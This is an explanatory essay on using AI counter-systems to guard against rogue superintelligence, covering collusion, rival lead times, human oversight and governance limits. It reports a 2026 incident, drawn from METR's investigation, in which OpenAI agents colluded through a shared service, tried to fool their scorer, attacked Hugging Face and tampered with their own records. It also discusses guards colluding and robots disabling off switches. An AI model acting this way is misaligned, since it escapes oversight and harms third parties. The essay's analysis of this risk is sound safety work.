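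Many different critics can be much safer than one. Suppose each critic has only a 20% chance of reporting a dangerous plan. With one critic, the plan gets through 80% of the time. With ten that decide independently, it gets through only 11% of the time (0.8^10). If the ten are copies that all decide the same way, it still gets through 80% of the time. Diversity therefore matters more than the number of critics, and it protects against collusion for the same reason that it protects against shared flaws.

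Drexler's argument is strongest for the question-answering systems he wrote it about. A guard that checks proposed actions could work in much the same way, by judging each action separately and forgetting it afterwards. A guard could not work this way if it had to hunt a rogue system across the internet, because it would need to remember what it had found, deal with the same opponent repeatedly and perhaps communicate with it. One rogue system and one equally intelligent guard are close to the worst case in Drexler's table, because a single agreement between them is enough for collusion.

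He calls the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude "ill-founded", and he is right that high intelligence alone does not establish it. But showing that some arrangement would prevent collusion does not ensure that it will stay in place. Developers are under pressure to give AI systems memory, internet access and the ability to work together, because these make the systems more useful. They may also wrongly believe that they have separated the systems.

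### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI made this mistake in July 2026, in the tests that led its agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

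OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents given these began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software. On 8 July, one agent began using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

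The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. They believed it would check whether they had solved the exercises in the intended way, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test probably did not include this check. The agents had already found a simpler way to cheat that apparently would have worked.

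The agents organised themselves quickly. One gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. The agents developed rules for sharing equipment, using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO", but still sometimes came into conflict. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little time left and pressed them to take these risks. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions.

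More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

This is strong evidence that AI agents can find each other and cooperate without anyone planning for it. The large number of participants did not prevent collusion, though Drexler expects numbers to make it harder. The other conditions mostly favoured collusion, because the agents had similar goals, could communicate freely and did not need everyone to take part. The separation failed because the agents shared a service for installing software, which nobody had intended for communication. OpenAI has also said that agents had already been using unauthorised message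 boards during training since May.

The attack is much weaker evidence about rival systems. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Redwood Research estimates that the other main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5%. The agents were pursuing the same goal, and nobody had told any of them to guard the others or offered a reward for reporting misconduct. We may therefore learn little from seven hundred copies of one model about whether rival systems would make a deal with each other.

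The inclination to help peers is nevertheless a warning for anyone who plans to use a copy of a model to guard it. The calculation about rewards applies to a guard that colludes only if it expects to gain something, but an agent that risks its own task for the group may not need much incentive. Developers could test this by offering some agents a reward for reporting the others, and by comparing copies of one model with models from different companies.

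METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and those systems were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

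### People who judge the guard

Even if the guard is honest, people have to decide when to believe it. They may be reluctant to contradict a system that is usually right and look mainly for evidence that supports its answer (confirmation bias). In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well non-specialists could judge the answers of an AI system they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

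In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants first answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. They were right 55% of the time at first and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better by always accepting its answers.

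Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) still reached the right answer. But for 20 of those 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Another 40 caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a system that was good at deception.

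Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better when the model was wrong. So a guard might be more useful if it had to present the best case against its own decision. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. The half who also received the model's suggestions for what to check were right 73% of the time, and the other half were right 74% of the time. In both groups, the research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

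These models are now old, and the participants were not trained overseers. Experts might notice more mistakes, but a more capable system would leave fewer that they could recognise. Recchia and colleagues re-examined earlier, more encouraging research and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it would be very small against a superintelligence.

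People can test a guard without being as clever as it is, if they already know the right answers. For example, they could secretly mix harmful actions they designed with an agent's ordinary ones and count how many the guard missed. If it caught all of 300 independent test cases, they could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. They would learn little about how it handles attacks they had not thought of, and a misaligned guard that could recognise the test cases would have a strong incentive to catch them.

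## Whether an equal counter-system would exist in time

The developer of the first superintelligence could use a second copy to guard it, but the copy would probably share its flaws. An independent guard of equal ability has to come from a rival, which first has to catch up. Testing the guard then takes more time, and the system it is supposed to stop may already be running.

Let L be the time the nearest rival needs to catch up, D the time before anyone notices that the first system has gone rogue, and S the time it takes to turn the rival's system into a guard that people can trust. If work on the guard starts only once the rival has a capable system and knows about the danger, the guard is ready after

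max(L, D) + S.

Suppose a system goes rogue on 1 January, a rival reaches that system's January level on 1 April, and the rival's makers need two months to prepare it as a guard. If someone has noticed the danger by 1 April, the guard is ready on 1 June. If nobody notices until 1 May, it is ready on 1 July. The rogue system may have kept improving in the meantime, in which case the guard would match its January version but be weaker than its current one.

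A careless developer can skip tests that a careful one needs, so a safe system will tend to arrive later than an unsafe one of the same ability. The makers of a guard could shorten S by doing much of the work in advance on weaker models, if their methods still work on stronger ones.

The delay matters most if the world's most advanced system goes rogue. If a follower's system goes rogue, the leader already has a stronger one that could serve as a guard. But the leader is also the first to meet any problem that appears only at a new level of ability. Rivals would have more time if the rogue system had to run on stolen computers, because it might not have enough specialised chips to train a better version of itself.

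### Leads in time and gaps in ability

How much a delay costs depends on how quickly AI is improving. If ability doubles every d months, a system with a lead of L months is more capable by a factor of

2^(L/d).

A three-month lead is a factor of about 1.7 if the doubling time is four months, and a factor of 8 if it is one month.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
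|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |

This treats ability as one number, which it is not. A guard that is behind overall might be ahead at finding hidden copies. The factor also doesn't give the guard's odds of winning, which depend on how much extra ability helps in the contest.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A three-month lead has therefore grown from about 2 points to about 3.5. A follower that always stays three months behind falls further behind in ability whenever progress speeds up.

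The gap could also grow while everyone follows the same path. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has funded AI safety work, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if better AI lets companies improve AI faster, whoever reaches each milestone first pulls away, whereas the ratio between leader and follower stays the same if all companies improve at the same constant percentage.

Suppose a company's systems take four months to double in ability, then two months, then one month, then half a month, and so on, and a rival follows the same path one month later. When the rival starts, the leader's systems are 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. Seven months after the leader started, they are twice as capable, and about three weeks later they are nearly five times as capable. The pattern can't continue, because it would produce infinite ability by the end of the eighth month. A shortage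 of hardware or the time experiments take would presumably interrupt it, but perhaps only after the leader was far ahead.

Cotra's argument assumes that the companies do not affect one another. But a follower can read the leader's publications, hire its staff or train a model on the output of the leader's model, a method known as distillation. Each of these helps the follower advance faster, unless the leader can prevent it.

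### How close the rivals are

The gaps between the leading American companies' released models are small. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for as long. By then 17 more models had taken the lead, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

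These figures track the leading model rather than the leading company, so they understate how long a company leads. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only clear differences would lengthen several leads moderately, though two models are almost equal if the difference between them is too small to measure.

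The top models were still close in late November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its most expensive setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one step lower. If one leading developer lost control of its best released model, its rivals would have a comparable one almost immediately.

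Everyone else depends on what those companies are willing to sell, or on open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader was clearly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so four months is a low estimate of the lag.

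A guard's skill at hacking may matter more than its overall score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old model at hacking. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.

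AISI cautioned that the narrower gap did not indicate whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a less encouraging result, putting the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models at hacking.

Estimates from the end of the year disagree about how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall up to nine months behind because American export controls had reduced their developers' access to chips and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The estimates differ partly because the nine months is a forecast,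 while Raschka measured how long open models had taken to reach scores that closed models already had. If ability doubles every four months, a three-month lag would make closed models 1.7 times as capable as open ones, and a nine-month lag would make them 4.8 times as capable.

Governments that cannot use American models may have to wait longer for an equal system. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

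A lag between open and closed models can help or harm defenders, depending on which side is behind. If criminals attack with an open model, defenders with access to closed models have had several months to prepare. If the leading closed model goes rogue, defenders who have only open models are several months behind it. Attackers can also do harm without the best model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per browser version. Developers of open models may also do little to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites tests in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

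### Models that stay inside a company

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the true gaps may be larger.

Cotra described how a company with a large lead could release a product slightly better than its competitors' and keep a much better system for its own research. It would earn less in the short term, but it might end up with a superintelligence that nobody else knew existed. A company with rivals close behind and investors who expected profits would find this strategy difficult. She therefore thought that when AI systems first began to automate AI research, the leading companies would probably be within a month of one another and still selling their best models. She was much less sure what would happen after that.

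A company can also withhold a model for good reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders are safer from misuse of the model, but they cannot use it to defend themselves if it escapes. Even a company willing to sell might ask more than defenders could pay, because it could use the same chips to train its next model. Cotra suggested that charities could prepare by buying chips, renting them out in ordinary times and taking them back for defensive work in an emergency. The charities would still need permission from the models' owners to run the latest models on those chips.

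Secrecy lengthens D as well as L. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, which may be long after they started using it themselves. Cotra wants them to publish their best internal results every three months, whether or not they have a product to release. She thinks test results would not be enough, because models soon reach the top score on each test and researchers have to write a harder one. She would also like to know how many of a company's software changes are both written and reviewed by AI systems, and whether a model has ever lied about something important and altered the records to hide it. The clearest signal would be a company's researchers making discoveries faster than before, but by then an acceleration would already be under way.

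Companies have reasons not to publish this evidence. News of rapid progress may attract imitators, news of slow progress may worry investors, and reports of lying are embarrassing. Companies might tell a government agency in confidence, but Cotra doubted that a few dozen officials could interpret the evidence quickly and persuade everyone else to act on it. She preferred that companies publish it, so that outside experts could examine the figures and sceptics could change their minds in public.

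Publication helps only if the company has noticed the problem. By the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

### Whether progress is accelerating

If AI research accelerated sharply, even rivals a month apart might not stay equal for long. The clearest acceleration so far came in 2024, when the annual rise in Epoch AI's index nearly doubled. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with greater use of training by reward. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete also began to rise about 40% faster in October 2024.

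Since then the index has risen in a straight line. If AI systems were already greatly speeding up their own development, the line might bend upwards, so its straightness is weak evidence against runaway growth. The index has no natural unit, and equal gains in points might represent increasingly large gains in what a system can do in practice. AI might also be doing more of the research while the remaining problems get harder, with the two effects cancelling out. Progress can also accelerate without machines doing the research. In 2024, people found better methods and the pace nearly doubled. Another such discovery could catch a follower by surprise.

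Direct evidence about AI's usefulness in research is mixed. Cotra described an experiment in which METR randomly allowed some software developers to use AI and forbade others. Those with AI finished their tasks more slowly, but she expected this to change as the models improved. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best model scored 56% on a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. But when Epoch had models play a complicated board game repeatedly, it saw little sign that they learned from experience. A system that could write a large program but couldn't learn from its own failed experiments would speed up a human research team without replacing it.

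A new AI system also needs chips as well as better software. Chips are made in factories, using machines that are built in other factories. Cotra expects AI systems to surpass the best human experts at every task a person can do on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She thinks they might then take a year or two to control enough robots to run this whole supply chain themselves. Until they do, the supply of chips limits how far a leader can get ahead.

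### The plan to use AI to make AI safe

Cotra reports that the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all have published plans to rely increasingly on AI systems for safety work. Once AI can automate AI research, much of its labour would go into making the next generation safe, and that generation would then help make its successor safe. A counter-system could be one product of this work. AI labour could also go into repairing software, preparing for epidemics and helping governments reach agreements.

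Cotra thinks the plan is sound in principle, though many people who worry about AI find it absurd to rely on the source of the problem to solve it. Cars helped criminals escape, but they also helped the police pursue them, and nobody today would expect a police force to manage without computers. Her main concern is that people may have much less time to adapt to AI. Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025, summarises her view as a window of "perhaps a year or less" between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that people cannot control. This estimate is a judgement, and in the interview she also allowed for two or six years.

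The plan needs a period in which AI systems are good enough to help a great deal but not yet too dangerous to control, and people have to notice when that period starts. If a system went from ordinary to superintelligent within days, the period would be too short to use. The abilities could also arrive in the wrong order. A model might be good only at making other models learn faster, and so no help with safety research, until it found a method that produced a general superintelligence. Or a model might learn to design a dangerous virus before any model could organise the defence against one. Cotra therefore wants people to start early on slow work that AI may not be able to speed up, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

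She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies will not carry it out. A company might have AI systems doing the work of 100,000 very capable people and assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. Companies have not said what share they would assign, and they would be under great pressure to use the labour to stay ahead of competitors.

The share of workers assigned to safety greatly affects how long the work takes. Suppose making a guard trustworthy takes 24,000 worker-months. With 100 workers, it would take 20 years. Finishing within a year would take 2,000 workers, or 2% of the 100,000, and finishing within three months would take 8%. Real research doesn't divide this neatly, since some experiments can't begin until others have finished. But even a modest commitment made in advance could shorten S far more than a large one that a company was still debating when the window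 closed. A law could require such a commitment, although Cotra doubts that regulators currently have the expertise to decide what counts as safety research.

Some of the AI workers may also be misaligned. Wiblin suggested that alignment would be the worst task to give an AI system that nobody trusted, and that it might be safer to use the system on other problems. Cotra disagreed, because a misaligned system might also do poor work on defences against disease to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon. Checking everything the systems produced would limit the work to human speed, but checking very little would give them the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems by restricting and monitoring them, even without fully trusting them. If that failed, people would have to solve alignment without AI's help, which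 would take far more than a year.

She does not think 12 months is enough in any case. If a clear warning came, she would want the world to spread the transition over ten years or more, advancing slowly and using each generation of AI for protection. She prefers this to a long pause, which might end in a sudden jump.

If every company worked at a tenth of the speed, the gap in ability between rivals would stay the same, and a follower three months behind would become one 30 months behind. The slowdown would help because people would still need the same amount of time to notice a rogue system, test a guard or agree on what to do, and the rogue system would improve less in that time. During two months of testing, it would become four times as capable if ability doubled every month, but only about 15% more capable if ability doubled every ten months.

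## What human control remains if the counter-system works

Suppose a counter-system is ready in time, defeats every rogue system and stays loyal to whoever commands it. People would be safe from the rogue systems, but one person or institution would command a machine that could defeat all the others. Everyone else would have to live with that commander's choices.

People would also need to be able to dismiss the counter-system. They would have to be able to notice when it did something they didn't want, stop it, and manage without it. Even an off switch that worked perfectly would be little use if a rogue system would attack once the counter-system was off. If people lacked any of these abilities, they would have lost control of the counter-system, even if it had never done anything wrong.

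### At the mercy of a kind guardian

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a theory of freedom that fits this case. It belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which holds that people are free when they are not at anyone's mercy. For Pettit, an agent dominates people if it can interfere with them arbitrarily and they have no control over whether it does, even if it never interferes.

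A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time for any reason may think twice before complaining about the roof, even if the landlord is kind and she lives there undisturbed for thirty years. With a long lease and a court to enforce it, she wouldn't have to rely on the landlord's kindness.

Pettit's standard for domination covers more than lasting control by a machine that pursues its own goals. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, by this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Pettit also requires that citizens share control equally. A counter-system that obeyed one president or chief executive would therefore let that person dominate everyone else.

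Living under a kind guardian is far better than extinction, and people already live at the mercy of governments with nuclear weapons. Someone who cares only about how people are treated may not mind domination in Pettit's sense. But the guardian would have to stay kind. A new commander could give different orders, or an update could change the system's goals, and people would then have no protection.

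### Rost's six conditions

Rost asks whether a superintelligence could acceptably hold limited authority over people. He deliberately chooses a favourable case, in which the system tries to do its job and has authority only over a specified field, such as watching for threats to humanity's existence. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. A counter-system that policed only other AI systems could fit this description.

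He sets six conditions, tests each on an existing institution, and then applies all of them to the superintelligence. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | An American court that used a secret program in sentencing | Fails, and may need new political theory |
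| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The dictators of the Roman republic | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | The European Commission | Fails, and may need new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | The European Union's warning system for national parliaments | Fails, but better institutions might help |
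| Resilience | Society can carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost traces these failures largely to the assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it. Better tools may reveal a superintelligence's reasoning if it is merely hidden, but if nobody could follow it even with full access, people cannot judge whether the reasons are acceptable.

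The same assumption keeps the checks on an institution independent. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. If three independent checks each fail 20% of the time, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time. But if every check depends on the overseers understanding the institution, and they fail to understand it 20% of the time, all three fail together 20% of the time.

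People might judge a superintelligence by its results instead. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but worries that the system could influence the measures people used to judge it. A guard's results would be especially hard to judge. If it reported that it had stopped 200 attempted takeovers in a year, people would struggle to tell whether any of them had been real. And in a year without threats, a useless guard would have as good a record as an effective one.

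Corrigibility raises a different difficulty, because it requires a superintelligence to accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it is aligned, but then its makers must already have solved the alignment problem. They might instead design limits that no amount of intelligence could escape, but nobody has shown how. Or the system might be too weak to resist, in which case it may also be too weak to do its job. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile, though people would then depend on it continuing to think so.

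One objection is that Rost chose conditions a superintelligence is bound to fail. He takes them from democratic theories that assume people can follow their rulers' reasoning, then applies them to a system whose reasoning people cannot follow. He replies that the conditions are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results, and that they separate problems people can fix by better design from problems they cannot. This reply shows that the conditions are useful for comparing human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever satisfy them. Someone who judges governments purely by results can reject the legitimacy test, but would still need a way to measure the results without relying on the system itself.

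Rost also acknowledges that he considers only one system. Several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, which could improve resilience and perhaps reduce domination.

### A company with the only adequate defence

The company that built a successful counter-system might be the one that commands it. Cotra describes how this could happen in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. As AI makes attacks faster and more numerous, people have to use AI to defend themselves. Software developers need it to repair flaws, auditors need it to detect fraud in the markets, and police might eventually need their own drones to stop murderers who use drones. Armies would need AI to defend against other AI-run armies.

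If AI improved itself so fast that the leading company pulled far ahead, neither other companies' systems nor ordinary human institutions could defend against the leader's AI. As Cotra puts it, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's model).

The police and the armed forces would then depend on one supplier. If the company had trained its AI to follow the company's values or its chief executive's orders, the state would be like a government whose staff were all foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best system to anyone and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army. Either could happen without a misaligned AI, because the danger would come from the people whom the AI obeyed.

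Cotra admits that this argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. A government could also seize data centres and arrest executives before the company was strong enough to resist. But it would have to recognise the danger in time, and it might hesitate to disrupt a company that already protected the country's banks and military bases.

Keeping several companies at the same level would prevent any one of them from becoming indispensable. Cotra sees a conflict between this and safety, because companies in a close race have less time to make their systems safe. Suppose ability doubles every month and proper testing takes six months. A company eight months ahead could finish the tests and still lead by two months, but when testing began its system would be 256 (2^8) times as capable as its nearest rival's. A company one month ahead would have a system only twice as capable as its rival's,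 but would fall behind if it tested for more than a month. A law requiring every company to test for six months would let them test properly without needing a large lead, provided that it also applied to companies abroad.

Cotra is more interested in two other measures. One would require a company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants it. This would stop a company from secretly keeping a far better system for itself. The company could still shelve a model it considered unsafe, as long as it also stopped using it. But buyers would include attackers. Taken strictly, the rule would also stop a company from using a model internally while offering it only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

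Her other measure would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. This would protect people from the company better than from the state, because a government that controls the legislature could change the law the models obey. Both measures need an outside body to check that companies comply.

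### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Some people have proposed deliberately giving a guardian much wider powers. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one to postpone what futurists call the Singularity, when superintelligence changes the world beyond anyone's ability to predict, until people had worked out how to make it go well.

His Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, but it would be strongly inclined not to increase its intelligence quickly or change its goals. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would help to end disease and poverty and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. Within 200 years, it would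 have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel argued that people cannot stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that human agencies are too slow to keep watch. He thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly while it redesigned itself. He disliked the idea of the Nanny and compared it to government, which he also found odious but necessary.

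According to Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel has a point that a system that doesn't redesign itself avoids one of the hardest of these problems. But its makers would still have to give it the right goals, and a mistake would matter more in a machine that could watch and restrain everyone.

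Critics cited Omohundro's argument that AI systems will seek power and resources. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to systems competing with equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals. But Russell's coffee robot has no competitors either, and it still disables its off switch. The Nanny might have a similar reason to stay in charge if it gave more weight to ending disease and poverty than to the handover.

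The Nanny's instructions also conflict. It must eventually give way to a more intelligent AI, but it must also prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, and a more intelligent AI is an obvious example. The rule about majorities is weaker than it sounds, because if a "strong" majority means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60% of people opposed. The Nanny itself would also predict what people would think.

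Other objections concerned the people who would build the Nanny. Goertzel conceded that installing it would require either unusual cooperation between the great powers or one party acting without asking the rest. He thought an open, democratic and international project would make the developers less likely to secretly program the machine to obey them. He answered "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw soon after starting the Nanny and be unable to undo their mistake.

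He also allowed that people might restart the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if they had not solved the problem by then. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever. A temporary guardian could thus become permanent, and after 200 years few people, if any, would know how to run the world without it.

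### Peace among machines

A balance among many systems avoids a single ruler, but the systems could keep the peace among themselves without protecting people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting one another over it, but invited no African representatives. Similarly, Brin's rival machines would expose one another for harming people only if they had some reason to object to that harm.

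People could lose control even if the machines never made a deal with each other. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, warned that people could slowly become dependent on AI systems and find them hard to replace, even if the systems stopped being obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general argument that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society as AI improved step by step, without a sudden breakthrough or any hostile machine. The paper argues that ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this loss, which could eventually amount to an existential catastrophe.

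People might lose influence over their government if AI takes over their work. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workers strike, it loses 40% of its revenue and has a strong reason to listen to them. If AI then does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 5%. People still have the right to strike, but it gives them much less influence. Soldiers can also restrain a government by refusing to fire on a crowd, but a government with AI-controlled weapons may not need soldiers.

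*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces people from paid jobs until they cannot afford to live. Nobody intends the result, and no single system causes it. A counter-system would have no rogue machine to stop, because every machine would be doing what its owner asked. The paper's remedies therefore focus on how society adopts AI and on making sure that people's needs are met.

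*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh assume AI will keep advancing without interruption, and it questions that assumption. Wars, shortages or a public revolt could interrupt the advance, and people might then take back some of the control they had handed over. A counter-system that worked well might make this less likely, because it would prevent some of the disasters that lead people to change course.

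People who are losing influence slowly also have time to use what they have left. While their votes still counted, voters could tax the owners of AI systems and share the proceeds, which would replace lost wages without requiring anybody to stop using AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider the outcome inevitable. They call for regulation, international coordination and much new research, and think people can strengthen their own influence if they begin early enough.

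### Keeping a guardian within limits

The usual first defence against a guardian taking power is to give it a narrow jurisdiction. Rost identifies three ways that jurisdiction could still grow. Legislators may see that the guardian performs well and lawfully give it more to do. It may exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards from a grateful public. And because many problems overlap, it can often argue that a neighbouring field belongs to its own.

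People could lose most of their control through lawful transfers alone. If legislators gave the counter-system 5% of their remaining decisions each year, after 20 years they would make only about 36% of the decisions they started with (0.95^20). Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules agreed in advance, and independent bodies to settle disputes about boundaries.

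Such limits need someone with the power to enforce them. The European Union's warning system lets national parliaments object to a proposed law, but the European Commission can keep the proposal anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments used the system to object to a proposed law on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support from member governments, not because it accepted the parliaments' objection.

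Divided command would prevent one person from using the guardian against everyone else. For example, five institutions sharing control could require four of them to approve any major action but let any two switch the guardian off. If each had an independent 50% chance of recognising a serious fault, enough of them would recognise it to switch the guardian off 81% of the time, compared with 3% if shutdown required all five.

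However, making the guardian easy to shut down also makes it easier for a rogue system to disarm, because the rogue system would have to deceive or take over only two of the five institutions. If it had an independent 10% chance of succeeding with each, it would succeed with two or more about 8% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would reduce this to one in 100,000 but make a faulty guardian very hard to remove. People could make this tradeoff less severe by keeping a weaker backup guardian that took over during any shutdown, though the backup would need commanders too.

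A guardian with an expiry date stops unless people renew it. Roman dictators held office for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the emergency. Rost credits this to limits on what a dictator could do alone and to a society that expected him to leave and could punish him if he didn't. A superintelligence might be under no such pressure. People might also renew the guardian automatically if they had come to depend on it. Refusing would be more realistic if they regularly practised running essential services without the guardian, while a backup kept watch.

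### Outside checks in 2026

Nobody has yet had to apply these limits to a superintelligence. Some outside checks on AI companies exist, but most are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models, maintain an internal team that checks the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

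The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord's text allows for governments to write its measures into law later. Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

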